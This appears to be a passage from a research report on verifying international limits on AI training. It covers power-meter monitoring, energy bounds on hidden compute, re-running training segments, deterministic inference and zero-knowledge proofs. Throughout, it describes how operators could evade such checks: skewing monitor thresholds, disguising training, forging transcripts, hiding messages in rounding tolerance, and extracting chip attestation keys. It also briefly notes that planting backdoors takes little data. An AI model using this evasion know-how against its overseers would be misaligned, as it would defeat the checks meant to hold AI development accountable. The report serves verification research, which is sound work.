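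The silent failures happen when the threshold is set too high. One set of recordings defines normal work, and a second set fixes the threshold. If only the second set includes idling, idling looks highly unusual, and the threshold rises until idling no longer sets off the alarm. In Kimpson's test, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. The monitor also raised no false alarms, so the verifier couldn't tell it from a working monitor with an honest operator.

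An operator could produce the same result on purpose by training while the verifier records. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, the check no longer detected the hardest of the disguised runs at all. Including training in the other set of recordings had a similar effect, because the check then classified training as normal.

The verifier can test for this by running some training of its own and checking whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all of such a test run, while the monitor with the misplaced threshold flagged 0.17%. But the test doesn't expose every fault. With the 5% corruption, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but missed the disguised run that was hardest to detect. A test run has to resemble the permitted work as closely as a cheater's run would, so the verifier needs examples of disguised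 training after all, though only to test the monitor.

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and make sure the operator cannot train during them. Inspectors should also spread the recordings over several days. In a rough test, a reference made from one session flagged 29% of text generation on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the same session. Starting to monitor therefore requires a demanding inspection, and if the operator replaces a model every few months, the inspectors have to come back each time.

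### One meter for a whole data centre

A single meter on a building's power supply would be much cheaper and less intrusive than probes on chips, but the signal from training would be harder to pick out because the meter would record the combined power draw of thousands of chips, fans and other jobs. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data, since companies rarely publish measurements from real sites. They took their model of training from Ko and Zhu (2025). *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* models each training step as a period of high power, lasting 55 to 80% of the cycle, followed by a period of lower power. Kimpson and colleagues had to invent their model of inference and have not checked it against real records.

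Their method looks for a pattern that repeats about once a second. The rate drifts because each step lasts as long as the slowest chip takes, and chips slow down when they overheat or when the network is congested. This drift makes a test for a single fixed frequency much less reliable. In the simulation, such a test detected 98% of training windows when the rate was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

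To follow a drifting beat, the program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly every frequency stands out from the typical level. It then searches for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

score = (total contrast along the path − total frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is the logarithm of the ratio between a frequency's power and the median power in that frame, and one step is 1/16 Hz. A training run produces a strong line whose frequency changes slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps from frame to frame, and the penalty for following it exceeds the contrast gained. Astronomers use the same technique to search for faint gravitational waves.

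At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method detected at least 96% of five-minute windows of undisguised training, even when the beat was very unsteady. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%.

The method searches for cycles lasting 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. This range includes Dominion's 2.5-second cycle but not the main cycle of the example run, whose steps take about six seconds. A verifier can also search for slower cycles, but this requires longer frames.

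Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways for the operator to hide training, at 46 settings. The method still caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. The strongest strategy they found hid 73% of five-minute windows, but they calculated that a verifier combining a whole day's evidence would catch 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Watching for longer would not help much with the rest, because in nearly all of them the evidence did not build up over time.

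With that strategy, the chips run at full speed but the model learns less from the same amount of computation. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model with 30 million weights this way, it needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss. A related strategy needed 267% more, and in the simulation the verifier caught every such run within six hours. If the lower figure held for large models, the example run would need 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 4.8 × 10^25. At $2 per chip-hour, that adds about $62 million to a bill of $66 million. A government that believed the model would bring a military advantage could easily pay this, so the extra computation mainly deters operators who are short of chips or time.

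A regular cycle in the power draw does not prove that anyone is training. Large batches of inference can produce an equally regular cycle, and the power controls of a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, produced a slow cycle of their own. A more basic problem is that the method can't measure the size of a training run, so it can't distinguish small runs that an agreement allows from larger ones that it prohibits.

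The biggest practical obstacle may be that data centres have begun to smooth their power draw to protect the grid. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the utility Southern Company now limits regular swings to 10 megawatts if they repeat every 0.2 to 10 seconds. The 50,000-chip job described in *EasyRider*, which swings by 28 megawatts, would probably break that limit. *EasyRider* proposes equipment in each rack that spreads sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 chips, where smoothing software completely removed the power pulses from training and slowed the work by less than 3%.

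Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, where the swings are still visible. That would work for batteries that serve a row of racks or a whole building, but not for Meta's method, which uses software to change the power draw of the chips themselves. An agreement could forbid such software at monitored sites, but then the operator would need another way to protect the grid.

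### Estimating the amount of computation from energy

To enforce a compute threshold, a verifier must know how much computation took place, not just what kind. Every operation uses energy, so a trusted meter should put an upper limit on the total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates this limit for an operator who is trying to cheat, using measurements from A100 chips.

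The difficulty is that operations use different amounts of energy. Calculations with more precise numbers use more, by a factor of 13.5 between the least and most energy-intensive formats tested. The values being multiplied can also change energy use by a factor of almost two, because they determine how many transistors switch. Energy use ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

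An operator could do the declared work at the low end of this range and claim that it was at the high end. The difference would pay for hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their cost + uncertainty in standby energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

If an A100 that can perform 3.12 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second spends 42% of that capacity on declared work, the uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation comes to about 143 watts. Uncertainty about the chip's standby power adds 41 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation, the combined 184 watts could power 3.6 × 10^14 hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The ratio can exceed one because the chip can work faster in less precise formats. At higher levels of declared work, the time left over on the chip limits hidden work, rather than the uncertainty about power.

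This is a worst case, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that any operator could reach it. In their experiments, they hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than honest work might have. The true maximum therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, as they expect for training a frontier model, the upper figure would be 0.66. Even the lowest of these figures would leave plenty of room for a forbidden run.

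More information brings the ceiling down. Each row in the table assumes everything in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most that could stay hidden, as a share of capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it, and the clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 |
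| Standby power of a chip that is already in use | 0.059 |

Even the last figure is imprecise compared with the limits under discussion. If the A100 result applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.059 of the site's yearly capacity would be almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American reporting thresholds and nearly 200 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The result might not apply, because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s with the chips' own energy counters, and a meter outside the chip would add uncertainty.

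Re-running the declared work on the verifier's hardware lowers the ceiling on hidden work more than any other single step that doesn't require guessing what the hidden work is like. But the energy an operation uses also depends on the chip's voltage, which rises with its clock speed. A verifier who re-ran the work without knowing the operator's clock speed would still have a ceiling of about one, barely lower than before, and no method of observing the clock speed from outside is ready for use.

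## Re-running samples of a training run

By re-running declared work, a verifier can find out how much energy it should have used. It can also check whether the declared code and data really produced the declared model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a design for this that requires the verifier to repeat only a small part of each run:

1. At random moments, the firmware on each AI chip saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory and computes their hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes, and nobody can work back from it to the data. The chip keeps the hash, and the operator keeps the copy.
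2. For every run, the operator keeps the training transcript, including the random seed and the order in which the model saw the data. It gives the verifier hashes of all this, which commit it to one version of events.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator must produce the transcript of the run that the chip was working on. A chip holds only part of a large model, but that part has to match the transcript.
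5. The verifier now picks segments of the transcript at random. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. The verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the recorded training steps and compares the resulting weights with the second checkpoint.
6. If the weights match, the verifier checks the transcript against the rules.

The times when weights are saved must be as unpredictable as the choice of segments, because an operator who knew the times could load different weights beforehand. Shavit proposes doing the re-runs on computers that both sides trust, so that the verifier never sees the data or weights.

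If the transcript is genuine, its checkpoints show the model's architecture and number of weights. Its settings show how the developer trained the model, including what share of the steps was reinforcement learning. The verifier can multiply the number of steps by the tokens in each step to get the total number of tokens, and use that to calculate the training compute, so it no longer has to guess the utilisation. It can also test the final checkpoint's capabilities.

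Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to check. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and finishes a run of about 10^25 FLOP in a month. At full speed, the run needs about 3,800 chips. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving them at least once that month. Inspectors who check about 770 chips a year, or 64 a month, then have a 90% chance of finding one that took part in the run. With a limit of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, they would have to check about 24,000 of the 100,000 chips every year. These figures apply to runs that reach twice the limit, because weights saved before a run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation.

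Monitoring 10 million faster chips worldwide for training runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can do 1,000 checks a year, so this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the operator falsified 1% of the example run by training on undeclared data for 10,000 of its million steps. The operator's best strategy is to pack these steps into as few segments as possible. The table shows how many segments the verifier must re-run for a 95% chance of including at least one falsified segment. It assumes that chips cost $2 an hour and that each checkpoint takes up 12 bytes per weight, including the optimiser's state, or 4.8 terabytes in total.

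| Steps per segment | Segments to re-run | Share of the run repeated | Cost of re-running | Storage for checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 258 of 1,000 | 26% | $17 million | 4.8 petabytes |
| 100 | 294 of 10,000 | 2.9% | $1.9 million | 48 petabytes |
| 10 | 298 of 100,000 | 0.3% | $200,000 | 480 petabytes |
| 1 | 299 of 1,000,000 | 0.03% | $20,000 | 4,800 petabytes |

Shorter segments make each check much cheaper, but the operator has to store far more checkpoints.

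Falsifying 1% of this run would let the operator train on 200 billion undeclared tokens. Smaller violations are much harder to catch. An operator who falsified only 100 steps could still train on 2 billion undeclared tokens. If the run is divided into 100-step segments, all the falsified steps could fall in one segment, and the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run for a 95% chance of finding it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few pieces of data are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Sampling is therefore better suited to enforcing limits on compute than to enforcing a ban on training with a small, dangerous data set.

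### Forged transcripts

Shavit's procedure builds on Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. The verifier checks that the initial weights look random, then re-runs some segments. It accepts a segment if

distance between recorded and re-run weights < ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because honest re-runs don't produce exactly the same weights, but it also leaves room for forgery. Later researchers constructed false records that passed the test, and according to Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, these could cost less to produce than honest training.

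Proof-of-Learning was meant to stop a thief who has the finished model but not the training transcript. An arms-control verifier has a harder problem, because an operator who breaks an agreement has the true transcript and may be willing to spend as much on a forgery as on the original run. Shavit left a provably secure method for this case as an open problem, but suggested some precautions. The operator could register its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will save. It could also be required to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a public random number generator, so that it couldn't pass off trained weights as an untrained starting point or present one long run as several short ones. Registering data in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run.

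In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to prove which data a developer had used that requires less computation. A model's memorization of text is especially strong just after training on it, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data listed just before it in the training transcript. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found this method reasonably fast but unable to reliably detect extra data that the developer had not declared. A model can have memorized everything on the list and still have been trained on other data, which is the violation that must be detected to enforce a ban on certain data.

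### Newer methods and their error rates

Liu and Sharma, Nguyen and colleagues, and Su, Yao and colleagues (*OVIG*, 2026) each proposed a method that re-runs segments of training, but they tested their methods on very different models.

| | Liu and Sharma | Su and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of model | 100 million to 2 billion weights | Up to 4 billion weights, at most about 1 billion of them trained | 100,000 to 500,000 weights |
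| Extra cost | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 14.3% more computation | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |
| Honest work rejected | None in theory | Up to 1.1% of segments | 0 to 4.4% of runs |

The largest of these models has one hundredth as many active weights as the example model. The overhead may also be a problem, since Shavit expected operators to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

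In Liu and Sharma's method, the training program adds an entry to a tamper-evident record after every update. The entry contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. To make a fingerprint, the program combines the weights in a fixed set of random proportions, which is quick enough to do at every step. Liu and Sharma proved that an operator who alters the weights without changing the fingerprint must alter many of them. Such a large change is easier to catch by re-running the update. The program re-runs a random 1% of updates, so it would have about a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified 300 updates.

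A verifier can also use the record to check whether a particular text was used in training. To confirm that a text was left out, the verifier needs access to the training data too. A treaty that banned training on certain biological data would require proof that the data was left out, so the operator would have to give the verifier, or a computer they both trust, access to its training data.

Liu and Sharma tried to defeat their own fingerprint by changing a finished model's answers to chosen texts while keeping the fingerprint the same. The check caught every altered version they report. But the re-runs take place on the developer's own machines, controlled by an obfuscated program that Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or modify. That assumption may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models they have set up, but a state could have its best hackers study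 the program for months.

Su and colleagues designed OVIG for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. Its verifier compares gradients, the adjustments that the next batch of data would make to each weight. Su and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring how much honest re-runs differed across ten kinds of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, then tripled the result for deployment. None of their attacks succeeded, including skipping data, using lower precision, and an adaptive attack that knew the tolerance and stayed within it while trying to change the model's behaviour. The adaptive attack succeeded against both Proof-of-Learning and the method of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting.

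OVIG uses segments of 2,000 steps, which reduces storage almost 2,000-fold compared with saving every step. But it is meant to catch only violations that show up in the gradients, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser's records. False alarms could also add up over many checks. When Su and colleagues reused a tolerance on a new data set, model setting or chip, OVIG rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% at worst. If errors are independent, 300 checks have a 15% chance of producing at least one false alarm at the average rate and a 96% chance at the worst rate.

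Nguyen and colleagues asked whether a verifier could check a training run without re-running any of it. In their method, SciCheck, the verifier trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics with those the developer submitted. This exposed some kinds of tampering, but fabricated runs that copied statistics from genuine training looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and only re-running segments caught them. The reference model would also be far too expensive for a frontier run, since the verifier must complete a full training run to produce it.

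### Why identical computations give different numbers

All these tolerances exist because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

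AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the order depends on the chip model, the software version and the number of requests that a chip processes together. Different chips also use slightly different approximations for functions such as exponentials. These differences are predictable if one knows the conditions. The only true randomness Cankaya found came from atomic additions, in which parts of a chip add their results to a total in whatever order they finish.

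In training, each step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so small differences accumulate and two runs that follow the same procedure end up with different weights. When a model writes text, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although it was set to always choose the most likely token. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 repeated inferences on the same input produced different tokens.

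### Re-running inference

A verifier has to re-run inference as well as training, because chips that the company declared as serving customers may have been training a model. Re-running a sample of the recorded requests shows whether the declared model produced the answers. The verifier can then work out how much computation the genuine requests took and ask what the chips did the rest of the time. The verifier cannot re-run requests from customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their text.

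The verifier also has to re-run some of the inference in reinforcement learning to check that the model generated its recorded attempts itself. Otherwise, an operator could train the model on answers from a stronger one and record them as the model's own.

Karvonen and colleagues check this with a method that tolerates rounding differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator records the seed that generated the noise, the verifier can reproduce it. The verifier feeds the recorded text into a trusted copy of the model and calculates, for each token:

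gap = total for the token the verifier would have picked − total for the recorded token

When the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. In honest runs this happened more than 98% of the time, and the remaining gaps were usually small. By averaging the gaps over 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly whether someone had replaced the model with a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. The method requires no extra computation from the operator. The verifier also needs less computation than the original inference, because a model can process finished text three to five times as fast as it can write it.

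Other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. These show that the model processed a text, but not that it generated the text, since an operator could run any text through it. DiFR reproduces the random choices made during generation, so it can show that the model generated the text, which a verifier of reinforcement learning needs to know.

The tolerance has to be wider if the operator uses several kinds of chip. With a 30-billion-weight model running on both A100s and H200s, DiFR still detected large changes but had difficulty detecting a small increase in the randomness of the output. Cankaya objects that an operator could exploit any tolerance by hiding messages in the permitted variation, or by making undeclared changes to the software to fit in extra work. Statistical checks can limit how much information leaks through hidden messages, but can't stop it completely.

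Cankaya would therefore have the verifier reproduce every bit. For this, the operator must record five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together

Only the last of these conditions changes while the model is running, and recording it adds one number to the log for each pass through the model. With these conditions fixed, standard inference software gave identical results every time unless it used atomic additions, which Cankaya found only in some software for compressed models.

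The verifier can re-run samples on different chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a model with 4 billion weights, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. The program is slow, but the verifier can use small samples. For a service that handles 2 trillion tokens a day, re-running 3,200 requests would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported 0.1% of all requests. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could do this if imitating the rounding makes the work ten times slower.

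Exact reproduction can also reveal requests that an operator secretly adds to a batch, because they usually change how the results of the declared requests are rounded. However, some newer software, such as that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the same result whatever the batch size, so an agreement might have to require software without this feature.

### The cost of exact reproduction in training

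Cankaya tested only inference. Training adds the backward pass and the exchange of adjustments between chips, and both can involve atomic additions. In the comments on Cankaya's draft design for a verification system, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), one reader objected that every part of the software, from the mathematical libraries to the data pipeline, has to be exact at once. A single unpredictable component breaks that exactness, and any update might break it as well. The reader added that the requirement would burden honest operators too, and would push serious work onto unmonitored chips.

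Cankaya replied that inference software is normally deterministic already, and that developers have their own reasons to want determinism, since it makes training more stable. The reader accepted this argument for inference but not for training. Cankaya called inference and training "different beasts" and suggested starting with inference and relying on tests of finished models until training verification is ready.

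Donaghy and colleagues have since measured the overhead that exact reproducibility can add to training. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 H100s for about a month, using software that gives exactly the same result on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The software fixes the order of every addition, rounds the same way everywhere, and calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence. Anyone can download the data and checkpoints and repeat any step on a single consumer device.

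The run took about five times as long as it would have with ordinary optimised software. At that rate, the example run would cost about $330 million instead of $66 million. Most of the slowdown came from the calculations rather than communication between chips. To save time, Donaghy and colleagues also used 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers, and the model learned somewhat less well. Open-1B took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the example run's total.

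A treaty might not need results that a laptop can reproduce. If the verifier used the same chip model as the operator, the software could keep the order of additions that suits that chip, and much of the slowdown might disappear. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek uses deterministic software for its V4 models and that DeepSeek claims the software slows them down very little. This is DeepSeek's own account, but it suggests that a factor of five is closer to the upper end of the range.

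Exact reproducibility would also reduce the storage needed. If the verifier accepts results within a tolerance, it needs the actual checkpoints, because two sets of weights that differ in a single bit have completely different hashes. If training is exactly reproducible, the operator can commit to a hash after every step, keep only occasional checkpoints, and recompute the weights in between when the verifier asks for them. Open-1B has a hash for every step but a checkpoint only every 100 steps. In the example, doing the same would reduce storage from 4,800 petabytes to 48 and still let the verifier check single steps.

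### Runs that the operator never declared

A faithful transcript of one training run does not reveal whether the operator left out other runs. Shavit's design uses the hashes that chips save automatically to detect such omissions. A hidden run on registered chips would leave hashes that match no transcript, and the operator would have to explain them.

This only works on chips that reliably save model weights. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and a chipmaker might help its own government by building in a way to switch the logging off. Shavit also knows of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so the verifier would have to exempt some chips at first. An operator could use the exempt chips for a forbidden run.

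Cankaya's draft replaces the chip logs with network cable taps, which could be added to existing data centres. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, and the operator must later account for randomly chosen stretches of traffic by re-running the computation that produced them. This is easier for inference than for training, because chips exchange far more data during training. The verifier must also know about the building that houses the chips. When a reader pointed out that the scheme fails if a state can build secret data centres, Cankaya agreed and called this an important problem to be solved separately, more by politics than by technology.

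## Checking a run without seeing its secrets

Re-running part of a training run requires a computer that can read the operator's weights, data and code. If the verifier owned that computer, it could copy them. The finished weights of the example model take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk, so an inspector could carry away a model that cost $66 million to train. If the operator owned the computer, the operator could program it to approve false records.

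Two rival states can't easily solve this by agreeing on a trusted supplier. Cankaya's draft design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which even an electron microscope could hardly reveal. Researchers have proposed three kinds of solution, and each requires the verifier to trust something different.

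| Approach | Evidence the verifier receives | What the verifier must still trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof about the declared computation | The mathematics, and a separate check for undeclared work |
| Attestation | A statement signed by the chip that did the work | The chip's designer, factory and physical protection |
| Retrofitted monitoring | The result of re-running random samples in a sealed room | Its own computer, simple optical parts and the guards |

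### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one for inference, the operator first commits to the model's weights by publishing their hash. It can then prove statements of this form:

I know weights that match this hash, and with them the model turns input x into output y.

To produce the proof, software turns the computation into a long list of equations, called constraints, which all hold only if every step was correct. The operator then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because a single multiplication can become dozens of constraints, each of which adds cryptographic work. The constraints also use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips round their results. Existing systems convert the model to whole numbers first, so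 the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At 40% utilisation, the same chip does the pass itself in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof takes almost 2,000 times as long.

Proofs of training must also cover the backward pass and the weight updates. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, takes about 15 minutes per training step. At that speed, proving the example run's million steps one after another would take 29 years, even if a step of a frontier model were no harder to prove than a step of Kaizen's test model. A newer system, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds per step with a 13-billion-parameter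 model, but it only works for a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000, which would bring the cost of the example run to $33 trillion.

### Proving a random sample of inference

As with re-running, the verifier can pick requests at random and demand proofs only for those. Cankaya's overview does this calculation for 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day, with proofs generated at zkLLM's speed. The last two columns show the largest share of requests that could plausibly be violations, at 95% confidence, after a day on which every proof succeeded.

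| Chips making proofs | Share of all chips | Proofs per day, 13-billion-parameter model | Violating share not ruled out | Same, for a model 100 times larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | 0.28% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | 0.028% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% | 0.028% |

A verifier with 100 chips checks only one request in 1.6 million but can still rule out a violating share above 0.028%. If the monitored chips were H100s at 40% utilisation and the violating requests were of average size, that share would amount to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP a year. That is slightly below the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so this is one of the few checks precise enough to be useful at that level.

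The last column is less certain. It assumes that the computation needed for a proof rises only with the square root of the model's size, as it did for the models zkLLM was tested on, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. Requests longer than 2,048 tokens would also take more computation to prove. Because zkLLM proves a whole-number version of the model, its result can differ slightly from what the customer received, so a verifier would need either to accept small differences or to use a proof that reproduces the chip's rounding. Cankaya calls reproducing the rounding an open problem.

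### The case for proofs of frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that such proofs look impractical only because of how researchers have built them so far. Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the operator publishes hashes of the data, the initial weights and a precise description of one training step.
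2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Separate devices hash the traffic between servers.
3. The verifier picks a step at random. The operator repeats it on its own chips and feeds the resulting numbers into the proof software.
4. The software proves that these numbers match the published hashes, and that a random sample of them follows from the declared calculation.

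Most of the saving comes from the last step, sampling, which cuts the work by a factor of roughly 100,000. A large multiplication in a model produces a table with millions of entries, and the proof covers only 4,605 of them. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be 1 in 10^20. The design also proves the chips' actual rounded arithmetic by splitting each number into whole-number parts. This takes an estimated 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

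A proof can also include a running total of the compute used and a condition that the total stays below a declared maximum. The operator could then show that a run stays within a compute threshold without revealing anything about the model's architecture except the number of layers and the approximate size.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs:

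| What the proof covers | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A whole training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

They suggest 10,000 proofs of the first kind, 500 of single layers, 100 of six layers and 10 of whole steps, which would cost $326,000 in total. The operator would also lose 2 to 10% of its training budget, mostly because it has to make training exactly reproducible. They think a proof of concept could be ready to deploy in about three years.

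The $326,000 buys limited assurance. If an operator falsified 1% of 100,000 training steps, ten whole-step proofs would have only a 10% chance of including one of them. The cheaper proofs would catch some of the other falsified steps, but each tests only a small part of a step. Raising the chance from 10% to 95% would take 299 whole-step proofs, which would cost about $4.2 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the worst case at $7 to $14 million. Even that is affordable for a run of this size.

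Checking a compute limit is cheaper, because an operator who trains for longer than declared needs extra data. If it uses α times the declared amount, and the verifier checks the input data of Q random steps, then

chance of detection = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching an operator who used twice the declared data. If the operator used only 10% more than declared, it takes 49 checks to reach the same chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a full check of the compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

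The technical argument is much weaker than the economic one, because most of these figures are estimates. The main measured figure is the slowdown from exact reproducibility, which was 1.6 to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The first target is a model with a million weights, 400,000 times smaller than the example model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and say failure would force them to redesign the whole method.

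The design is also limited to pretraining in a single data centre, and to models that use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which made up 40% of the compute in the earlier example. Developers also split single layers among the chips of one server, which then have to exchange data. With today's software, making that exchange reproducible reduces its speed by 64 to 89%.

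Honest operators would sometimes fail a check as well, so a cheater could blame a real violation on faulty hardware. In large data centres, about one calculation error goes undetected per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The example run takes 33 million chip-hours, so it would contain 330 to 3,300 such errors, and the operator couldn't reproduce the steps in which they occurred. If each error fell in a different step, 300 random checks would have a 9 to 63% chance of hitting at least one.

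Even with these proofs, the verifier needs trusted hardware. A proof about a declared run doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, and an operator could invent a consistent history of a run that never took place. The design prevents this with the devices that hash traffic between servers. The verifier must either install these devices itself or rely on signed statements from the operator's network cards.

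### Chips that sign statements about their work

Signed statements take much less computation than proofs. A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that isolates a program from everything else on the computer. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

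Asokan describes two systems that use attestation for AI. The first, Laminator, runs training inside a protected part of an Intel processor and signs hashes of the training data, the model's architecture, the settings and the finished model. The verifier then knows that this data and these settings produced this model. Another protected program can examine the data and sign a result, such as the share of records with a certain attribute. The verifier can link the two signed statements because both contain the hash of the same data. The parties to a treaty could use these linked statements to show that a model's training data contained no banned biological sequences, if they agreed on the program that searches for them.

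Laminator added at most 0.32% to training time, but only for small models that classify text, images or tables. Its successor, PAL\*M, combines an Intel processor with an H100 and handles language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It slows training by 5.7% when the data stays on disk, which is the usual case, and by 0.01% when the data fits in memory. Examining the data takes 63 to 70% longer when the data is on disk, but the operator only has to do this once per data set.

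*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a similar system, AICert, which uses a simple security chip that most servers already contain. AICert signs a record of the software, the data and the resulting weights. It works only for fine-tuning, and at publication no third party had audited it or tested how well it resists attack.

Attestation suits a customer who wants to confirm that a cloud company is running the right program, but an arms-control verifier faces an operator who owns the chips and can take them apart. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted Intel's attestation keys and showed that an attacker could also use them to defeat Nvidia's protection. PAL\*M relies on the same two technologies. A Chinese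 verifier would also have to trust that Intel and Nvidia had not helped the US government.

### Chip guards designed for rivals

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider commercial designs like these too weak for a treaty, partly because chipmakers rush to release new products and customers can't judge how secure those products are. They propose putting a separate "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor would sign claims about what the chip has done, and could also block forbidden work. Such designs are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs.

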